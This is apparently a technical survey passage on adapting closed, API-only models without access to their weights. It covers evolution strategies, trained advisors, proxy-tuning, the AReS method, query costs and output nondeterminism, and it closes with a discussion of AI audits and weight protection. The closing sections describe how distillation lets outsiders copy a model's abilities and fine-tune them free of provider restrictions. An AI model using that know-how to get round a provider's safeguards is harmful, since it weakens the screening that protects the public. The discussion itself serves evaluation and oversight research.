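A caller with access to several closed models can train a program to choose between them. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds a coordinator from a 0.6-billion-parameter language model but trains fewer than 20,000 values. About 10,000 of these are in a small layer that takes the language model's internal activity as input. At each of up to five turns, this layer selects one of seven models and assigns it to plan, carry out the work or check the answer. The seven models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

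Xu and colleagues perturbed the coordinator's trained values, although they could have backpropagated through it. They used a simpler version of CMA-ES that learns a separate noise scale for each value and does not store a d × d matrix. Each update tests about 32 perturbed coordinators, with 16 complete runs of each to average out chance. The total budget was between 1,500 and 40,000 runs. Even 40,000 runs allow only about 78 updates and 2,500 perturbations, far fewer perturbations than there are trained values.

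TRINITY made an average of 21.9% fewer errors than the next-best method on four benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and programming. It also did better than every model in its pool. It scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a record at the time.

Xu and colleagues found that the policy-gradient method REINFORCE did much worse than their evolution strategy. They attribute this to noise drowning out the gradient, because each trained value has only a tiny effect on the reward, which is 1 or 0 at the end of a run. This is consistent with the example with advice A and B, where the error was independent of the number of weights but still large, and would be larger if the choices made less difference to the answer. A caller with few trained values and a noisy reward may therefore do better with perturbation, while perturbing all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter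 advisor would give far noisier estimates than backpropagation.

Another option is to select among the outputs instead of changing the prompts. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on agents behind an API "impossible" and tries to imitate its result. It collects trial runs from the closed model and uses them to train a separate model, called a value function, to predict how well an unfinished run will turn out. For each new task, the closed model starts several runs at once, and the method gives more weight to those with better predictions. The weighted runs approximate those of an agent trained with reinforcement learning. However, the method can select only behaviour that the closed model already produces fairly often.

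Proxy-tuning adjusts outputs more directly. The caller fine-tunes a small open model, measures how much each possible next token's log-probability changed, and adds those changes to the large model's log-probabilities. Nakajima and colleagues cite a question-answering test in which proxy-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter model raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 62.7%, compared with 63.1% for fine-tuning the larger model directly.

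That result came from an open model, whose token probabilities anyone can read in full. Proxy-tuning also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* likewise uses open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, in place of a closed one and reads their logits. Neither method would work with GPT-6 Astra, which returns no token probabilities.

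### Changing the system or changing the model

Training an advisor changes how the advisor and the closed model behave together, but leaves the closed model's weights unchanged. Other customers therefore get the same model as before, and so does the caller after removing the advisor.

Training an advisor has the advantage of leaving the closed model's weights unchanged, so the model can't lose earlier abilities. Asawa and colleagues took two advisors that had learned users' preferences and tested them on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was about as accurate with either advisor as it was alone. Fine-tuning the weights, by contrast, can damage earlier abilities, as the experiments with evolution strategies showed.

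Output-only access rules out training in the sense of changing a model's weights, regardless of variance or the number of queries. If training instead means improving a system's performance on a task, the fourth premise is false, because Black-Box Tuning searched over 500 values, TRINITY searched over fewer than 20,000, and Asawa and colleagues did not perturb any weights.

It is harder to say how much a caller loses by not training the model's weights. Asawa and colleagues tested this with an open 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Kalamang translation. The model scored 31.2 before training, 39.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter advisor, and 42.4 after reinforcement learning on its own weights. The advisor gave about 70% of the gain from training the weights, in a single comparison on one task.

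An improvement in the system also doesn't prove that the closed model has become more capable. An advisor that learns some Kalamang can pass that knowledge on, and could even write the whole translation. Asawa and colleagues think that their advisor filled gaps in GPT-4o mini's knowledge, and that GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points because it had fewer gaps. When they trained an advisor for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, accuracy did not improve significantly, which they attribute to the advisor having no new knowledge to add.

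None of these experiments compares prompt-side training with training the weights of a frontier model, and none teaches a skill that both the closed model and its helper clearly lack.

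## Query cost, noisy answers and routes that need no gradient estimate

A caller who estimates gradients through an API pays for every answer, and the answers are noisy. When training a few hundred parameters, the cost is affordable and noise is often the larger problem. Several methods avoid both problems by using the API's answers to train a model the caller owns.

### What a training run would cost

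Suppose a caller trains 500 values, such as an attached image's coordinates in a random subspace, and would need 100 updates with exact gradients. For each update, the caller steps both ways along 20 random directions and asks 16 questions at each point, which takes 2 × 20 × 16 = 640 calls. In the worst case under the descent lemma, training needs (500 + 20 − 1)/20 = 25.95 times as many updates, or 2,595 updates and about 1.66 million calls.

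Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists prices effective from 31 August 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model on the list, costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A call with 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens therefore costs a tenth of a cent. The same calculation for larger numbers of trained values gives:

| Trained values | Updates | Calls | Cost |
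|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,595 | 1.66 million | $1,660 |
| 1 million | 5 million | 3.2 billion | $3.2 million |
| 7 billion | 35 billion | 22 trillion | $22 billion |

The last row is hypothetical, because an API caller has no way to perturb the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Time is also a constraint because each update depends on the answers from the previous one. At ten seconds per update, the run with 500 values takes about 7 hours and the run with a million values about 19 months. Testing more directions in parallel would shorten the run at little extra cost. Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing, but any extra delay would lengthen every update.

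A real run could be much cheaper than the worst case. If the loss had an effective rank of 100, training a million values would take about six times as many updates as with exact gradients and cost $387. It is unknown whether a closed model's loss has an effective rank that low in the values a caller can perturb.

For a small number of values, answer length and model choice can affect the cost more than variance does. At 3,000 tokens per answer, the 500-value run costs about $25,700. Claude Fable 5.1 costs ten times as much per token, so the same run would cost about $257,000.

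### Why the same request gets different answers

Much of the noise is deliberate, because models normally sample tokens at random. At a temperature of zero, they should always choose the most probable token. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this by running AI agents five times on each of 20 questions. At zero temperature, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions every time, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. The Gemini endpoint at first gave nearly identical results even at a temperature of 0.7, and it responded properly to the temperature only after the researchers changed another sampling setting.

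The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many requests together, and the number in a batch changes the order in which it adds numbers, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is.

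One different token can change everything after it. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, which agreed for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers also vary with the number and type of processors, and most of all in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

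A provider can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, but the caller can't control whether it does. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from fixing the order.

Token probabilities are less noisy than the generated text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models 50 times on the same prompts and compared the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01%, and for about 1% the difference reached 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where a small change in a logit has the most effect. It was similar in models with 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Each model ran on a single processor, so a commercial service that spreads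 a model over several may be noisier.

Many APIs do not return these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested them from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and 23% returned them (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Availability can differ between services even for the same model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that Google's Gemini API did not return them but its Vertex AI platform did.

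The model may also change without notice. Chauvin's group queried 189 endpoints every hour, over more than four months in total, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected models with published weights. A provider can produce the same signal by changing its software or hardware as by changing the weights, and the providers that replied to questions would not give details. At that average rate, an update is unlikely during a 7-hour training run, but one or two would occur during a 19-month run. A prompt trained on the old model might work less well on the new one.

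### The smallest usable perturbation

Observation noise adds as much error as the random choice of direction when the noise's standard deviation s is √2 times the typical change in score from one perturbation. Below that point, halving the perturbation scale σ quadruples the noise's share of the error.

Take a caller who trains the pixels of an attached image, with brightness measured from 0 to 255. Suppose that random noise with a σ of one brightness level typically changes the model's chance of answering correctly by 0.001, and that larger perturbations have proportionally larger effects. The smallest σ at which noise does not dominate is then s/(0.001 × √2). It depends heavily on how the caller measures the score:

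| Score | Noise (s) | Smallest σ |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the right answer, 100 questions | 0.001 | 0.7 levels |
| Share correct, 100 sampled answers | 0.05 | 35 levels |
| Share correct, 1,600 sampled answers | 0.0125 | 9 levels |
| Share correct, 250,000 sampled answers | 0.001 | 0.7 levels |

The first row assumes that serving noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on each question, which is about what a range of 5% over 50 runs implies. The other rows assume that the model is right half the time.

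Without token probabilities, the caller needs 2,500 times as many answers to use an equally small perturbation, at a cost of $250 per evaluation. The caller could instead use a perturbation of 35 levels, but this covers the image in visible static. The change in score may no longer be close to linear over such a large step, so the measured slope may be a poor guide to the gradient. Rounding also limits small perturbations. Image files usually store brightness in whole levels, so at a σ of 0.7, about half the pixels would round back to their original values.

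If small changes to the image don't affect the model's output, the slope is lower and the smallest usable σ is larger still. Zhang's group reports that GPT-4o behaves this way.

### One pass of queries, then local training

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, adapt image classifiers with a method called AReS, which uses the API only to prepare a local model:

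1. Send each training image to the API once and record the probability it gives for each class.
2. Take an openly available image model, add one linear layer, and train that layer to reproduce the API's probabilities.
3. Add a frame of adjustable pixels around the images and train it on the correct labels, using backpropagation through the local model.
4. Classify new images with the local model alone.

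They compared AReS with two methods that estimate gradients through the API. BAR trains one pattern of pixels for all images, and BlackVIP trains a small network that generates a pattern for each image. With 16 training images per class, the average results on ten datasets were:

| Method | Accuracy | API calls, all datasets | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closed model without training | 57.2% | 0.12 million | – |
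| BAR | 61.4% | 613 million | 186 hours |
| BlackVIP | 62.9% | 754 million | 198 hours |
| AReS | 65.4% | 0.02 million | 3.7 hours |
| Pixels trained with the closed model's true gradients | 74.4% | 17 million | 9.8 hours |

The call counts include calls made during testing, when AReS needs none. The model treated as closed here was CLIP, whose weights are public, so Zhang and colleagues could compute the true gradients used in the last row. That row shows that changing the pixels can help more than it did with BAR or BlackVIP.

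AReS reduced the number of calls by over 99.99%, but its accuracy depends on the local model. It scored 68.8% on photographs of food, compared with 85.9% for CLIP alone, and 43.2% on car models, compared with 65.2% for CLIP. In another test, where the closed model specialized in skin disease and the local model had been trained only on everyday images, AReS scored 63.6%, barely above the closed model's 62.5%.

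Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on satellite images with ten types of land use, with 160 training images:

| Method | Accuracy | API cost, training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training | 59.4% | $14.60 |
| BAR | 59.1% | $72.20 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 |
| AReS | 87.2% | $0.30 |

The researchers attribute the failure of BAR and BlackVIP to GPT-4o's robustness. In one example, GPT-4o described the pattern added to a picture of a flower and still identified the flower correctly. Robustness would reduce the slope these methods try to measure, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-4o did not return class probabilities, so the researchers asked it to write a confidence score for each class, and such scores may not respond to small changes in the image. The training budget was also small. Testing 8,100 images cost $14.60, so the $57.60 spent on training BAR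 paid for about 32,000 calls, enough to evaluate the loss on all 160 images about 200 times. On a similar task, BAR trained about 37,000 values. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the methods would have failed with a larger budget or a better score.

The gain of 27.8 points comes from the local classifier that AReS uses in place of GPT-4o, not from an improvement in GPT-4o itself. Much of the gain would have been possible without GPT-4o. In the CLIP experiments on the same dataset, training the local model on the labelled images with no API calls reached 80.1%, compared with 85.7% for AReS.

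Withholding probabilities also weakens AReS, even though the method estimates no gradients through the API. When Zhang and colleagues gave AReS only CLIP's most likely class for each image, accuracy fell to 70.7%. A full ranking of the ten classes gave 80.6%, hardly better than local training alone.

The theory behind AReS gives the method only limited support. Zhang and colleagues prove that the local model's loss can be close to the closed model's once each has its own best pixels. But the proof assumes that the two models' outputs stay close after the pixels are trained, and step 2 only makes them similar beforehand.

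### A proxy that needs few calls

Proxy-tuning fine-tunes a small model and adds the resulting change in its outputs to a large model's outputs, so training requires no API calls. An extension, Consistent Proxy Tuning (CPT), includes the large model's outputs in the small model's training loss, which trains the small model to correct the combined output. This requires an API call for every training example.

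*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* replaces most of those calls with predictions. The method queries the large model on about 1% of the examples, selected to differ from each other. It then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts values for new inputs from similar known ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The small model trains on these predictions, and the method queries the large model again only when the uncertainty is high.

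With Llama 2 models, this took 1.38% as many training calls as CPT. Average accuracy on 11 language tasks was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model before training | 55.92% |
| Proxy-tuning, no training calls | 84.92% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned and used alone | 85.33% |
| 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with LoRA | 85.79% |
| CPT | 86.41% |
| Limited-call method | 86.85% |
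| 13-billion-parameter model, all weights fine-tuned | 88.58% |

The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model alone achieved nearly all of the improvement over the original 13-billion-parameter model, from 55.92% to 86.85%. Calling the larger model during training and use added about 1.5 points. On one task, the method still worked well when the Gaussian process had learned from only two of 8,551 examples, which also suggests that most of the improvement came from the small model.

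A smaller test used Qwen-Plus, a commercial model whose API returns the five most likely tokens at each step. The task was to decide whether one text implies another. With 31 calls to train the Gaussian process, accuracy rose from 90.91% to 93.45%, or seven more correct answers out of 275. The 14-billion-parameter proxy alone reached 92.36%. Unlike AReS, this method must still call the API and get token probabilities for every new question.

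### Distillation and fine-tuning by the provider

A caller can also train a local language model on the text of the API's answers, which is called distillation. The caller sends each question once, then uses backpropagation to make the local model more likely to give the same answer. At a tenth of a cent per call, 100,000 answers cost $100, regardless of how many parameters the local model has. The information in the answers and the local model's ability to learn from it limit the result.

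If the provider sells fine-tuning, the caller can have the closed model itself trained with backpropagation. The gradients still vary with the choice of examples, but they contain no error from random perturbations, so the number of parameters doesn't limit what the caller can achieve. The provider does limit it, by deciding which models customers can fine-tune, what data it accepts and how long training can last.

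### Closed weights and outside evaluation

Outsiders can't change a model's weights through ordinary API queries, so withholding the weights prevents them from retraining the model this way, and better gradient estimators won't remove that protection. But they can use distillation to transfer some of the model's abilities to a local model, which they can then fine-tune without restriction. The AReS experiments suggest that this transfer works poorly when the local model lacks the relevant knowledge. A provider that sells fine-tuning gives up part of the protection, so its safeguards then depend on how it screens training data and tests the resulting models.

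Providers can make both gradient estimation and distillation harder by withholding token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues cite work that used these probabilities to recover a model's final layer, a small part of its weights. But the same probabilities help outsiders check whether a model has changed. Chauvin's method sends the single letter "x" every hour and compares the average log-probabilities of the first token in the reply. In tests on open models, it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators who assess a model assume the API will keep serving the same one. Verifying this without probabilities takes far more queries.

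Evaluators may want to know what a model could do after fine-tuning, for instance because its weights might leak. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classifies fine-tuning as white-box access, and queries alone cannot replace it. Training a prompt or an advisor can show that a system built on the model is capable of a task, though the advisor may have supplied some of the knowledge. Failure is weaker evidence about the model's capabilities, because fine-tuning the weights might still have succeeded. Fine-tuning a distilled copy measures what the copy can do, which may differ from what the original could do.

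Provider-run fine-tuning would give evaluators accurate gradients without giving them the weights. Evaluators would need access to the model they are assessing, and possibly exemptions from the restrictions on customers, since a test for dangerous abilities may require data that the provider would normally reject. They would also have to disclose their training examples to the company they are evaluating.

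Evolution strategies could in principle avoid that last difficulty. The provider would make copies of the model, perturb each one's weights using a numbered random seed, and run the evaluator's questions on every copy. The evaluator would grade the answers privately and return one score per seed, and the provider would use the scores to calculate the update. The evaluator would never see the weights, and the provider would see the questions but not the grading criteria. The variance of the estimate would matter again here, but fine-tuning experiments with 30 copies per update suggest the number of evaluations could be manageable. The provider would still have to agree to the arrangement and run all the perturbed copies.
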